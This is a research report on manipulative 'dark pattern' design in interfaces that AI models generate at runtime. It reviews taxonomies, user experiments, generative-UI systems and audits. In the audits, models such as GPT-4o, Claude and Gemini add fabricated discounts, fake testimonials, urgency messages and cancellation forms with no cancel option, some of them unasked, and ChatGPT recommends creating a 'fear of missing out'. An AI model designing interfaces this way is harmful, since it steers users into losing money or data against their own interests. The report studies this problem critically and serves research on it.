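# Manipulative design in interfaces that AI models generate at runtime

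## What is a dark pattern, and must somebody have intended it?

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, against their interests. Standard examples are a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel, and a countdown clock on a sale that never ends. Many researchers and designers now prefer the term "deceptive design", partly because "dark" also describes skin tone. *Theorizing Deception* (2024), a review of research in the field, records this shift. Several statutes still use the older term, which has the advantage of covering designs that pester or coerce people without deceiving them.

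Until recently, people built interfaces before any user saw them. AI models can now compose a screen at the moment of use, choosing its buttons, wording, layout and order of steps for one person. A runtime-generated interface like this may contain a dark pattern that no designer drew and no manager approved, either because the model learned such patterns from the web or because somebody tuned the system to raise sales, clicks or approval. Whether anyone has then manipulated the user depends on the definition of manipulation, which dark-pattern researchers dispute. This report covers manipulation by layout and flow, not manipulation in a chatbot's conversation, which benchmarks such as DarkBench measure.

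### From a list of tricks to an ontology

Harry Brignull, a user-experience practitioner, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and set up a website naming the tricks he had seen, many of them on shopping and travel sites. He used "bait and switch" for an interface where the user sets out to do one thing and something unwanted happens instead. In 2018 he added "confirmshaming", which means wording a refusal button to embarrass whoever presses it ("No thanks, I hate saving money"). His list had twelve types by then, and sixteen after a revision in 2023. In 2018, the design researcher Colin Gray and his colleagues grouped Brignull's types, along with some of their own, under five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action.

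Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) measured how common the tricks were, which neither list had done, in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They took the English-language shopping sites from a ranking of 361,102 popular websites, and *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) gives the number of these shops as 11,286. A crawler then found product pages, added goods to the basket and went on to the checkout. Software split the text of these pages into segments and grouped similar segments into 10,277 clusters. One researcher narrowed these to 1,768, which the team examined by hand, using screenshots and visits to the sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11.1% of the total, and popular sites were more likely to have them.

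| Category | What it contains | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Low-stock and high-demand messages | 679 |
| Urgency | Countdown timers, "ends soon" messages | 481 |
| Social proof | Notices of other customers' activity, testimonials of unclear origin | 325 |
| Misdirection | Confirmshaming, visual interference, trick questions, pressured selling | 270 |
| Obstruction | Services that are easy to join and hard to cancel | 31 |
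| Sneaking | Goods slipped into the basket, hidden costs, hidden subscriptions | 26 |
| Forced action | Compulsory registration | 6 |

These figures are minimum counts, and they miss some kinds of pattern more than others. The analysis worked on text, so it would usually miss a pattern made of colour, size or position. It found the 25 cases of visual interference only because of the words attached to them. The crawler also stopped at the checkout and never tried to leave a service, which probably explains why obstruction looks so rare. To check patterns that change over time, the researchers revisited the sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 countdown timers, 157 were false, because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the timer ran out.

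Mathur and colleagues also described each type by how it affects a user's decision. A design may put unequal burdens on the choices, hide its own influence, create false beliefs, withhold or delay information, or restrict what the user can choose. Confirmshaming burdens one choice more than the other, but users can see how it is trying to influence them. The researchers did not count most features that encourage impulse buying, such as extra photographs of a product, because in their view these persuade people without subverting the decision.

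Lists of dark patterns kept growing, and *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reached 68 types. Meanwhile, regulators had begun to coin their own names for tricks that academics had already named. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged 262 entries from eleven academic, practitioner and regulatory sources into a hierarchy of three levels. The top level has five general strategies that could appear in any technology. The second has 25 "meso-level" patterns, each of which describes an expectation that the design defeats. The third has 35 "low-level" patterns, which are particular executions on a screen and so the most likely to be detectable by software. For example, the strategy of obstruction includes the "roach motel" (easy to enter, hard to leave), which in turn includes the "immortal account", which its owner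 cannot delete. The ontology also reclassified nagging, previously a strategy, as a kind of forced action, and added a new strategy, social engineering, which includes urgency, scarcity and social proof.

A membership cancellation page can show all five. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives short definitions that fit such a page well. *Interface interference* uses the design of the screen to push people towards one option, as when "Keep my membership" fills a bright button while "Continue to cancel" sits beneath it in small grey type. *Forced action* makes people do something extra before they can use a function, such as entering a phone number before they can continue. *Social engineering* works through social pressure or common biases, such as a line saying that most members stay, or a list of everything the member is about to lose. The paper reproduces a cancellation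 screen of this last kind, written by a language model.

*Sneaking* hides or delays information that matters. The page offers a one-month "pause" without saying that billing will then resume automatically. *Obstruction* makes the task needlessly hard. The member joined online in a minute, but to leave she must call a call centre during office hours. The categories overlap in borderline cases, and a coder could file a compulsory exit survey under forced action or obstruction. They differ more sharply in what the user can see. Sneaking works only while she does not notice it, whereas forced action happens in full view, which is why Gray and colleagues class it as coercive.

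### Whether dark patterns change what people do

The wide use of dark patterns does not prove that they work, as Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a set of slides for California's privacy regulator. Still, firms probably would not use them so widely if they did nothing. The experiments behind the slides appeared in an article of the same name by Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), two researchers at the University of Chicago. They recruited large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census, for what looked like an ordinary survey. After about ten minutes of questions, the researchers told participants that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection service, which would charge a monthly fee after a free period, and let them accept or decline. Participants believed that their own money was at stake, but nobody paid, and the researchers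 explained the deception afterwards.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions. The control version had two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", and 11.3% of people accepted. The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" saw a refusal option that said they did not want to protect their data, and those who picked it had to give a reason. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people could not skip until a timer ran out, then a confusingly worded final question. In that version 41.9% accepted, 3.7 times the control rate.

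The milder design may be more troubling. Aggressive screens made people angry, but Luguri and Strahilevitz found no such backlash against mild ones, so a firm could use them to more than double its sign-ups while losing little goodwill. Less educated people were also significantly more susceptible to the mild version. Once dark patterns were in use, the price of the service made no difference to acceptance. In a second experiment, which tested the techniques separately, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act at once did not raise purchases of a costly service. Urgency was the second largest category in the crawl of shopping sites, so a pattern's frequency seems a poor guide to its effectiveness, although a deadline may well work differently when people are buying something like discounted shoes.

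Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra tested whether people who care about their privacy can protect themselves from dark patterns, using a mock streaming service with real film titles and six privacy choices at sign-up. They told half of the participants to protect their privacy as far as they could, and left the other half to choose as they normally would. The instruction helped somewhat, according to the University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive*, but even participants who were trying to protect their data gave up more of it when they faced visual interference, added hurdles or repeated requests. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* puts the sample at more than 1,700 people (a later university account gives more than 1,500) and reports that the designs worked on rich and poor, young and old, and people at every level of education.

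Evidence from real browsing is less uniform. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had Americans install a browser extension that replaced cookie banners with one of six randomly chosen designs and carried out users' choices where it could. With a neutral banner, 61% accepted all cookies during a week of ordinary browsing. When the banner hid the "reject" option behind an extra click, rejections fell by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on sites the researchers had told people to visit. Moving "accept" to the top raised consent by 3.8% at most, and greying out the alternatives raised it by less than 2%. On a cookie banner, then, adding a step affects choices more than changing a button's colour. This may not hold on a cancellation page, where people have more to lose and are likely to read more carefully.

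This evidence shows that design changes behaviour, but not that the change is for the worse. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026) object that much of the debate infers manipulation from effectiveness alone. They instead start by finding out what a person wants. In an experiment with 7,430 people in six EU countries, they first asked each participant how much it was worth to keep personal data from third parties. They then offered two entertainment packages that differed in data protection and price, and set the discount for giving up the data €2.50 below the participant's own figure. Anyone who took the discount had chosen against a preference stated minutes earlier, and lost part of the payment for doing so.

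On a plain screen, 38% did this, compared with 47% on screens with dark patterns. Hiding the information had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points. A confirmation page that summarised the choice and let people change it made no measurable difference. A second experiment tested two versions of an emotive screen with loaded words and a coloured button. Mistaken choices rose by 18 points when the design favoured the worse option and fell by 15 points when it favoured the better one. If any design that influenced people's choices counted as a dark pattern, both versions would qualify.

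People designed every screen in these experiments, and everyone in a given group saw the same design. The studies show that layout and flow can lead people to act against their own preferences. They leave open what to call the result when no person designed the layout.

### A screen without a designer

Suppose a member asks to cancel and a model generates the page on the spot. The page has a large bright button for staying, a small grey link for leaving, and a list of what she will lose. No person wrote or reviewed it. The operator (the business that puts the interface in front of users) may have asked only for a cancellation page, and the model reproduced what such pages usually look like. Or the operator may have been adjusting the system to raise the share of members who stay, and pages like this one had scored well on that measure.

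Several definitions would exclude the copied page because they require intent. Brignull originally described a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users". Luguri and Strahilevitz speak of designers who "knowingly" confuse people, and Li and colleagues of "intentionally crafted" designs. Some researchers reserve the word "antipattern" for interfaces that affect behaviour by accident. Gray and colleagues, however, count a design that impairs informed choice as a dark pattern "regardless of the designer's intent". The difference mattered little while every page had an author whose purpose one could guess, though even then it could be hard to say who was responsible. Mathur and colleagues found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, so a shopkeeper could install a false activity notice without designing it.

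The best-known defence of the view that manipulation requires intention is *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This view is appealing because manipulation is a wrong that one party does to another. The victim is used for someone else's purposes, which does not happen when a person trips over a badly placed kerb. On this view, the copied cancellation page is harmful, but nobody has manipulated the member. The optimised page is harder to classify, because the operator intended to keep members but did not intend to produce this page or exploit this weakness.

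That gap is the main problem with the account. An operator who sets a target and avoids looking at the screens gets the same benefits as a manipulator, and the less it knows, the safer its position. The account also requires covertness, but confirmshaming and forced action both work in plain sight, and a definition that excludes them does not describe what the field has been cataloguing since 2010. A defender can answer that "manipulation" implies blame, that somebody must bear that blame, and that the remaining cases should have a different name. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it does not help the member decide what is wrong with her screen.

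Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, does not require manipulation to be secret, and he weakens the requirement of intention. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) he argues that a manipulator aims to get someone to do something and does not care whether the method shows that person any reasons to do it. This carelessness makes the influence manipulative, even without a plan to exploit a weakness. The account fits the optimised page well, because a system adjusted to raise the share of members who stay will rate a useful reminder (the member has paid until June) and a nearly invisible link equally if they keep the same number of people. The operator has an aim and has chosen a method that takes no account of the member's reasons. On Klenk's view, that is enough for manipulation, even if nobody foresaw the grey link.

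The account fits the copied page less easily, because the operator was not trying to influence the member, and it is doubtful that a model completing a familiar layout has an aim in the required sense. Calling the model indifferent adds little, since indifference is a failing only in something that could have cared. The account is also too broad. Shops choose pleasant music and manufacturers choose attractive packaging to increase sales, without considering the customer's reasons. If that is manipulation, the word no longer distinguishes a hidden fee from the extra photographs that the crawl of shopping sites excluded.

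*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) proposes that a system manipulates when it behaves *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Intention can then be investigated from outside, without establishing what goals a model actually has. One could remove the reward for keeping members and see whether the grey link goes away. If it does, the system was using the link to keep people. The link would probably disappear from the optimised page but remain on the copied page, because there the model draws it grey whether anyone stays or not. But the member sees the same page in both cases and is as likely to give up. A definition that counts only the optimised page as manipulative may be right about the systems, but users need protection from both pages.

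Some accounts define a dark pattern by its effect on the user. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) reviewed 20 papers and found several related concerns rather than a single definition. These include harms to the individual, which Chen and colleagues summarise as financial loss, invasion of privacy and cognitive burden. None of these harms depends on what the designer intended. If the page costs the member three more months of fees that she meant to avoid, she loses the same amount whether the layout came from a product team, a copied convention or an optimiser.

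The objection is that incompetence has effects too. A badly translated form can produce as many unwanted purchases as a trick question, and it seems odd to put the two in one class. *Beyond Dark Patterns (2023)* partly addresses this by counting a design as a dark pattern when it lacks something that the standard version of the function includes, and the difference benefits the system's owner to the user's detriment. Random faults would not consistently favour the owner, so a run of faults that all did would suggest something other than chance. However, a single fault that does so by chance still counts, and someone has to decide what a standard cancellation page includes. The transaction test needs no such standard, but it requires knowing the user's preferences beforehand, and it compares groups of people who saw the same design. When only one person sees a page, there is no group to compare,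 so the test has to be applied to the system that generates the pages.

Much of the disagreement eases if we separate whether a screen is a dark pattern from whether somebody manipulated the user. The first depends on the design and what it does to people, so a screen can be a dark pattern even if it has no author. The second depends on conduct, and carelessness in Klenk's sense seems a better guide to it than a plan to deceive, at least where an operator has chosen what the system should maximise. The copied cancellation page would then be a dark pattern with no manipulator behind it. If an operator learns of the page and leaves it running, however, keeping the grey link becomes the operator's own choice.

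## How does a model build an interface while it is being used?

Systems that generate interfaces differ in how much of the screen people design in advance. In some, the model fills in a template. In others, it assembles parts from a component catalogue (a fixed set of approved interface parts). In the least restricted, it writes the whole page as code. A model can reduce the option to cancel a membership to a small grey link only if the software around it lets it choose size and colour, which many systems do not.

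| Arrangement | What people fix beforehand | What the model decides | On a cancellation page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Layout, buttons, order of steps | Which template to show, and the text and figures in it | The model can word the list of what the member will lose |
| Component catalogue | The look and behaviour of each part | Which parts appear, in what order and with what wording | It can also put three offers ahead of the exit |
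| Whole page as code | The instructions and tools the model works with | Almost everything on the screen | It can also shrink and fade the exit link |

### Templates and catalogues

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Templated UI" for systems in which a model selects ready-made widgets from a fixed library and fills them in. MCP Apps, a standard from Anthropic and OpenAI, usually gives the model about as little freedom. It lets an outside service send a chatbot an interactive page along with text. *Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) lists Claude and ChatGPT among the chatbots that display such pages inside the conversation. The page is typically pre-built, according to Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025), and the chatbot shows it in a sealed-off frame. The model decides when to call the service and what to request. If the page contains a dark pattern,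 a person probably put it there, as on an ordinary website.

In A2UI (2025), an open specification from Google, the model acts as an agent for the user or for a business and sends the app a structured message instead of a page. The message names a catalogue of component types and lists the components to draw. Each component has an identifier and a type, such as "Text" or "Button", and a container also lists the components inside it. The app checks the message against the catalogue's rules, looks up each type and draws its own version of that component. The agent can send prices, names and other data separately, so it can change a figure without resending the layout. When the user presses a button, the app reports this to the agent, which may reply with new components.

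The agent cannot send program code. It can call only functions that the catalogue lists, and some of these, such as opening a web address, run only after the user clicks or taps. Version 1.0 also removed brand colours from the messages so that the app controls the styling. Google presents these limits mainly as a security measure that lets an app show a screen from another company's agent without running that company's code.

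Catalogues of approved components restrict persuasion much less. The agent still chooses the words, the order and the next step. If the catalogue contains a prominent button and a plain one, the agent can decide which option gets the prominent one. It can also make leaving tedious without any special component, by sending one approved card after another. A catalogue therefore prevents some dark patterns only if its designers had them in mind.

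Some systems fall between these arrangements. In Jelly, a research system that Xie and Xie describe, the model writes a structured description of the user's task and its information, and fixed rules turn that description into a screen. Other systems give the model ready-made maps and calculators and have it write the page around them.

### A page written from scratch

Google Research's system, described in a paper by Leviathan and colleagues, has the model write the entire interface. When a user types a request such as "Compare the best air fryers on the market", one of the paper's test prompts, the system adds it to a long set of instructions. An early version, about 3,000 words long, directed the model to act as an expert developer and build an interactive application even when a sentence would be enough. For example, if a user asked for the time, the model was supposed to produce a working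 clock. The instructions also included the date and, if the user had shared it, their location.

The model then follows a set planning routine. It works out what the user wants, chooses a kind of application, searches the web for facts, lists about a dozen possible features and drops the weak ones. A tool server runs the searches and finds or generates pictures. The server returns some results to the model, which can use them in the plan, and sends others straight to the user's browser to save time. To show a photograph of an air fryer, for example, the model writes only an image tag containing a search phrase, and the server supplies the picture when the page loads.

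Next, the model writes the page as a single document, including its styling and program code. Small programs called post-processors repair common faults, and the browser shows the result without human review. The paper lists nine from an early prototype. They insert access keys for services such as Google Maps, correct faulty code, remove misplaced citations, deal with icons that do not exist and report errors. None of the nine checks for dark patterns, and the published instructions do not mention them. One rule, that every factual claim on the page must rest on search results, might exclude some dark patterns. A model that obeyed it would not invent a notice that only two air fryers were left, but it could still give one air fryer a much larger "buy" button.

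The team tested whether people liked the pages by drawing 100 random prompts from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and removing eight. Two raters judged each pair of results. They preferred the generated page to ordinary formatted text in 82.8% of comparisons, and the text in 13.9%. On a second set of 100 prompts that the team chose itself, including the air fryer example, raters preferred the generated page 90.5% of the time.

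The team also hired 18 freelance web developers to build pages for the same prompts, and released the pages as a dataset called PAGEN. The developers were paid $100 to $130 a page, spent three to five hours on each, and could use AI tools. The paper summarises the comparisons as Elo scores, where a higher number means more wins. On the LMArena prompts, the developers' pages scored 1800, the generated pages 1736, and formatted text 1438. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the developer's page half the time and the generated page 35.3% of the time, and otherwise had no preference.

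Raters saw finished pages, so the scores don't reflect the wait, which can be a minute or two. Showing the page as it arrives cuts the wait by about half. Reliability depends heavily on the model. On the LMArena prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced faulty output in 60% of cases and the newer Gemini 3 in none.

All these figures measure which page people preferred. Nobody asked the raters whether a page had steered them, and a preference score could easily miss steering, since mild dark patterns did not anger people in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. PAGEN does not fill this gap, because the team wanted pages that put the user's experience first, without outside considerations such as search rankings. The study shows that a model can build pages people like. Because neither the developers nor the model had anything to sell, it does not show what a model would build for a business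 with a sales target.

### What people can use in late 2026

Google brought the research into its products in November 2025. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) announced "dynamic view" in the Gemini app, where the model designs and codes a new interface for each prompt. Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps* describes a second experiment, "visual layout", which produces a magazine-style page with photographs and interactive modules. This sounds closer to assembling ready-made parts, though the description does not confirm this. In April 2026 the app also began to place interactive simulations inside conversations, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app now builds interactive simulations from a single prompt*.

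Google Search first offered generated interfaces to paying subscribers in the United States, in its conversational AI Mode. In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users and that everyone would get generated interfaces in Search for free that summer. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* that by August they had started to reach AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries of search results. Google says Search assembles components such as tables, graphs and simulations in real time, but it also credits the model's coding ability, so these answers may well mix the second and third arrangements. The fitness trackers and other "mini apps" announced for subscribers are code.

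OpenAI added "Intelligent UI" to ChatGPT in October 2026 with its GPT-6 model, including for free users. Answers can combine text with graphics, buttons, forms and charts, and the model can also build calculators and games (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*). The games suggest that the model writes its own code, but the buttons and forms could come from a catalogue of ready-made components. News coverage of the launch does not establish which method it uses.

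Anthropic's Claude writes whole pages, called artifacts. *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI* (Pathak, 2026) describes building share-portfolio dashboards and a budgeting tool this way. Many artifacts are mainly for viewing. *TASKARTISAN* (Chen and Pavel, 2026) sampled 100 of 934 data-analysis artifacts that users had shared and found that only 20 had controls beyond simple navigation. People who open a shared artifact see a page that already exists, so only its creator used it as an interface generated at runtime.

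A2UI reached its first stable version on 11 November 2026. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) lists Atlassian, Alation, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with A2UI. In Jira, Atlassian's software for tracking work, an agent that lacks a detail can ask the team for it through an interactive card. Alation uses A2UI for feeds of business figures and charts. A2UI screens can also appear in Claude and Gemini through MCP Apps, so the frame that usually holds a pre-built page may hold one an agent has just composed.

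Nobody appears to have documented a shop or subscription service that generates its checkout, sign-up or cancellation pages at runtime. A firm could do so without disclosing it, and a customer who sees only one version of a page would have no way to tell. Atlassian and Alation use the technology in workplace software, and Google's more commercial examples, such as a dinner plan that combines available restaurant tables with taxi prices, are illustrations. Google comes closest to selling through such interfaces, because its Gemini app offers both generated interfaces and shopping features. *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* introduced the two together, though as separate features. The shopping features include product listings, comparison tables and prices from a database of more than 50 billion listings.

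### Where commercial pressure can enter

The generated cancellation page is therefore still hypothetical, although the technology to build it exists. Commercial pressure could shape such a page through the model's training data, the operator's instructions, data about the user, the choice among several drafts, or later training on how users behave.

A model learns page design from existing pages and code, and many of those pages are meant to sell things. The model might repeat their dark patterns without being asked, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens. It can also pick up such patterns after training, from pages it is shown as examples. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the web for relevant interface examples each time it makes a page and passes them to the model with the user's question.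 For a cancellation page, the search would presumably return real cancellation pages.

The operator's instructions affect every page at once. When Leviathan and colleagues rewrote the short passage on style in their prompt, the colours, fonts, and generated images and icons changed throughout. A line asking the model to stress the benefits of staying might affect every page too. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (Conklin, Capra and North, 2026) proposes storing design rules in text files called "skills", which a model loads whenever a task matches the file's description. The paper's examples protect users, for instance by requiring that people can reverse any destructive action. But organisations can add their own files, and one about retaining members would work the same way.

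Written instructions leave a readable record, but their effects are harder to inspect because designers cannot see every interface a generator may produce. *GUIDE* (Wu, 2026) addresses this with a tool that adjusts the generator based on the changes designers make to its screens. Twelve practitioners who tried it preferred the adjusted results. The tool passes on whatever preferences designers show in their edits, so a team that kept enlarging the "stay" button could teach the generator to do the same without writing the rule down.

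A request to the model can include data about the user. Google's early prototype included location, and AI Mode can now draw on Gmail and Google Photos if the user connects them. Google does not say whether this information affects the layout of generated screens. A2UI also has a setting, off by default, that makes the app send the agent all the current data behind a screen with every message, which may include what the user has entered in other fields. To protect sensitive values, A2UI lets a server insert them into the screen after the model has composed it, so that the model never receives them.

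A system can change what users see by selecting among a model's outputs, even if the model stays the same. In the system of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a model first writes a scoring scheme for each question, with weighted criteria such as clarity and visual structure. The system then generates several versions of the interface, scores each out of 100, and starts the next round from the best one and its evaluation. It stops when a version scores 90 or after five rounds. If an operator replaced these quality criteria with a prediction of how many members will stay, the same process could produce an interface with a nearly invisible exit link.

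Training on user behaviour would go further, because it changes the model itself. Leviathan and colleagues see potential in systems that adapt to "additional context and human feedback", but they don't specify the feedback. It could be users' considered ratings of a page, or it could be clicks, purchases and abandoned cancellations. If an operator trained a model to treat abandoned cancellations as successes, the model could keep hiding the cancellation option even after the operator deleted every instruction about keeping members.

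## Do models produce dark patterns when nobody asks for them?

If a model has learned dark patterns from the web, some should appear in its pages even before an operator trains it to increase sales or sign-ups. Researchers have tested this by requesting ordinary pages and measuring the default rate, the share of generated screens that contain a dark pattern that nobody asked for. The rates they found range from 30% to about 66%, depending on the kind of screen, the wording of the request and what the researchers counted as a dark pattern. All of these studies examined code that models wrote for developers or designers, rather than screens that models generated for live users.

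### Shop pages from neutral requests

Colin Gray, whose ontology of dark patterns most of these studies use, told Fast Company Middle East that an experiment with ChatGPT, reported in *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2025), was among the first to provide evidence that generative tools can introduce deceptive patterns. The experiment gave 20 people with some programming knowledge a fictitious shop that sold well-known brands of trainers and its own shoe, "The Schu". Half asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for a product page, and the other half asked for a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then made two more requests in their own words, to sell more of the shoe or get more newsletter sign-ups.

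The researchers wanted the model to make the design decisions, so they kept only conversations with neutral requests. They discarded any in which the participant named a design element such as a button, told the model to enlarge or highlight something, or used a word like "force". A request such as "We need to get more people to buy our product" was acceptable. They also dropped incomplete submissions, which left 20 of the original 50.

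After the two business requests, all 20 pages contained at least one dark pattern, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts the model made up (18 instances), undue visual prominence (17), testimonials (11) and limited-time messages (11). A few pages had the newsletter box already ticked.

Only six of the 20 pages (30%) produced by the plain opening request contained a dark pattern, and these patterns were mostly mild, such as putting the shop's own shoe first or making it stand out. The widely repeated result that every page had a dark pattern describes pages made after participants had twice asked for more sales or sign-ups. Participants had not asked for deception, though it can help to produce the outcome they wanted. The higher figure may be more relevant to businesses, since most shops want more sales.

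Some of these patterns are open to dispute. The shop did not exist, so the model had to invent any review or discount it put on the page, and a developer might replace these with real ones before launch. Krauß and colleagues also added four types to the existing ontology, including fake discounts and placing a product first, and concede that these additions are arguable. Without the added types, some of the 20 pages might have been counted as free of dark patterns.

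ChatGPT's replies, however, make it harder to see the designs as innocent. ChatGPT described them as using "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof" and recommended messages to create a fear of missing out. It gave anything like a warning in only one reply, where it suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions", a concern more for the shop than for its customers. Three other conversations included hints that some content was a placeholder. Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked directly about morality, only four raised concerns about fake reviews or pressure on customers.

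To see whether other models behaved similarly, the researchers gave the requests from five of the conversations to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's final pages contained two to six dark patterns, Gemini's contained zero to two, and the original ChatGPT pages contained one to nine. Gemini sometimes proposed changes without putting them into the code, so its low count is weak evidence that it avoids dark patterns. In one conversation, Claude warned about legal and ethical problems after adding what it called "several aggressive tactics to increase newsletter sign-ups".

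### An audit of 1,080 shop components

Twenty conversations are too few to compare models or kinds of page. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of prompts instead of participants to generate 312 parts of shopping sites, such as carts and login boxes. They found a dark pattern in over a third. They published a larger audit, *Deception at Scale*, in 2026.

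The larger audit tested DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta. Each model produced 15 types of component under three sets of instructions. One set mentioned nobody's interests, one stressed usability for the customer, and one stressed business aims such as larger orders and returning visitors. The researchers ran every combination six times, which gave 1,080 components. Annotators with backgrounds in interaction design labelled them using Gray's ontology, and a pattern counted only if at least two annotators agreed on it.

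| Instructions to the model | Components with a dark pattern (of 360) | Share | Total patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress the user's interests | 168 | 46.7% | 263 |
| No interests mentioned | 189 | 52.5% | 294 |
| Stress business interests | 246 | 68.3% | 504 |

Overall, 603 components (55.8%) contained at least one dark pattern, and 330 contained two or more. The default rate was 52.5% (middle row). Mentioning business aims raised the rate by almost 16 percentage points and the number of patterns by 210, of which 175 were interface interference. User-centred instructions lowered the rate, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. This may be partly because ordinary usability advice overlaps with persuasion. Chen and colleagues saw models use vivid gradients on sales banners for the sake of high visibility. In their follow-up experiment, more specific protective prompts lowered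 the rate somewhat further.

The type of component mattered far more than the instructions. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a dark pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, 81.9% of cancellation forms and 81.9% of account-creation forms. The rate was 6.9% for order tracking and 5.6% for search panels. The overall average therefore depends on which components the researchers chose, and including more search panels would have lowered it. For a particular generated screen, the rate for that type of component is a better guide than the average.

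The cancellation forms resemble the hypothetical page where staying is easy and leaving is hard. Some listed the benefits the member would lose. One warned that a promotional price might not be available to anyone who came back. The most extreme offered a "Pause Membership" option but no way to cancel. Some of these forms came from prompts that did not mention retention.

The rate of dark patterns varied less between models than between kinds of component. DeepSeek-V3 produced a dark pattern in 46.3% of its components, GPT-4.1 in 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta in 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.7%. Only DeepSeek's differences from Grok and Gemini were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that models built for step-by-step reasoning may be more capable of deceptive design, because Grok and Gemini are both such models. Four models are too few to show this, and GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly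 from Grok or Gemini.

All of these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of the models that generate interfaces in ChatGPT and Gemini in late 2026. The older rates are a poor guide to current ones, which could be lower if better models follow a user's interests more closely, or higher if they are better at producing whatever makes a sales page effective.

### What the annotators counted

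The annotators in the larger audit relied partly on the models' explanations of their designs, which no shopper would see. After labelling 30 components, they decided that pictures alone were too ambiguous. The researchers therefore added three questions to the prompt, asking each model to describe and justify its design, explain what would make the component appear, and list everything a user could do with it. The annotators identified many of the dark patterns from these answers rather than from the code.

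The models' explanations matter most for colour, which accounts for 226 of the 1,061 patterns. Typically, a model said it had made a button red to create urgency or green to create a positive association. Shoppers see only the button, but two identical red buttons could be labelled differently if one model mentioned urgency and the other mentioned the brand's colours. Asking a model for its reasons also prompts it to give one, whether or not that reason had anything to do with how it produced the design, and marketing writing contains plenty of reasons for red buttons. The field experiment on cookie banners suggested that colour may not influence people much anyway.

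The annotators had better grounds for using the models' answers where the code left out behaviour. The researchers excluded JavaScript, which makes web pages respond to events, so a generated sign-in box could not pop up by itself. A model might explain that the box would appear "after browsing the site for a set time", but neither its answer nor the picture included a way to close it. The audit found 109 cases of forced registration or sign-in, and the annotators needed the explanations to identify them. Such a box would block the shopper if it were built as described, but the models only described this behaviour and did not build it.

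The audit recorded 114 cases of hidden information, and the most prominent were forms that collected personal details without a privacy policy. About two-thirds of the relevant membership forms and half of the account-creation forms lacked one. These omissions are hard to interpret because each model produced only the component it was asked for, with no page around it. On a working site, the privacy policy might be linked in the footer.

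If all 340 of the doubtful colour and hidden-information labels were disregarded, at least 297 of the 1,080 components, or 27.5%, would still have a dark pattern. Of the 603 components labelled with a dark pattern, 273 had exactly one and the rest had more, so removing 340 labels could clear at most 306 components. The real figure would probably be well above 27.5%, because this calculation assumes that the doubtful labels fell almost entirely on components with nothing else wrong. The earlier audit, in which annotators worked from screenshots without explanations, found a rate of over a third, although it used different models and a different labelling scheme. Models therefore do produce dark patterns without being asked, but the claim that they do so more than half the time depends on contestable labels.

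These are also judgements about designs. No users tried the components, so the audit cannot show whether a form would have led anyone to spend money or give up data against their wishes. It cannot show whether models do worse than people either, although Chen and colleagues compared their results with the 2019 crawl of shopping sites by Mathur's team. Interface interference made up 63.2% of the patterns in generated components, compared with 5.6% of those on human-made sites. Social engineering made up 14.0% and 91.0% respectively. They concluded that models tend more towards steering people visually, whereas human designers use such tactics "more sparingly".

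The crawl cannot support that conclusion, because its text-based method missed most of the visual patterns that the annotators of the generated components looked for. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it also covered whole shops, where notices about other customers' purchases naturally appear. The overall rates are also hard to compare, because the crawl counted shops and the audit counted components. A fair test would have the same annotators label a mix of human-made and generated versions of the same component without knowing which were which.

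### Cookie banners and account deletion

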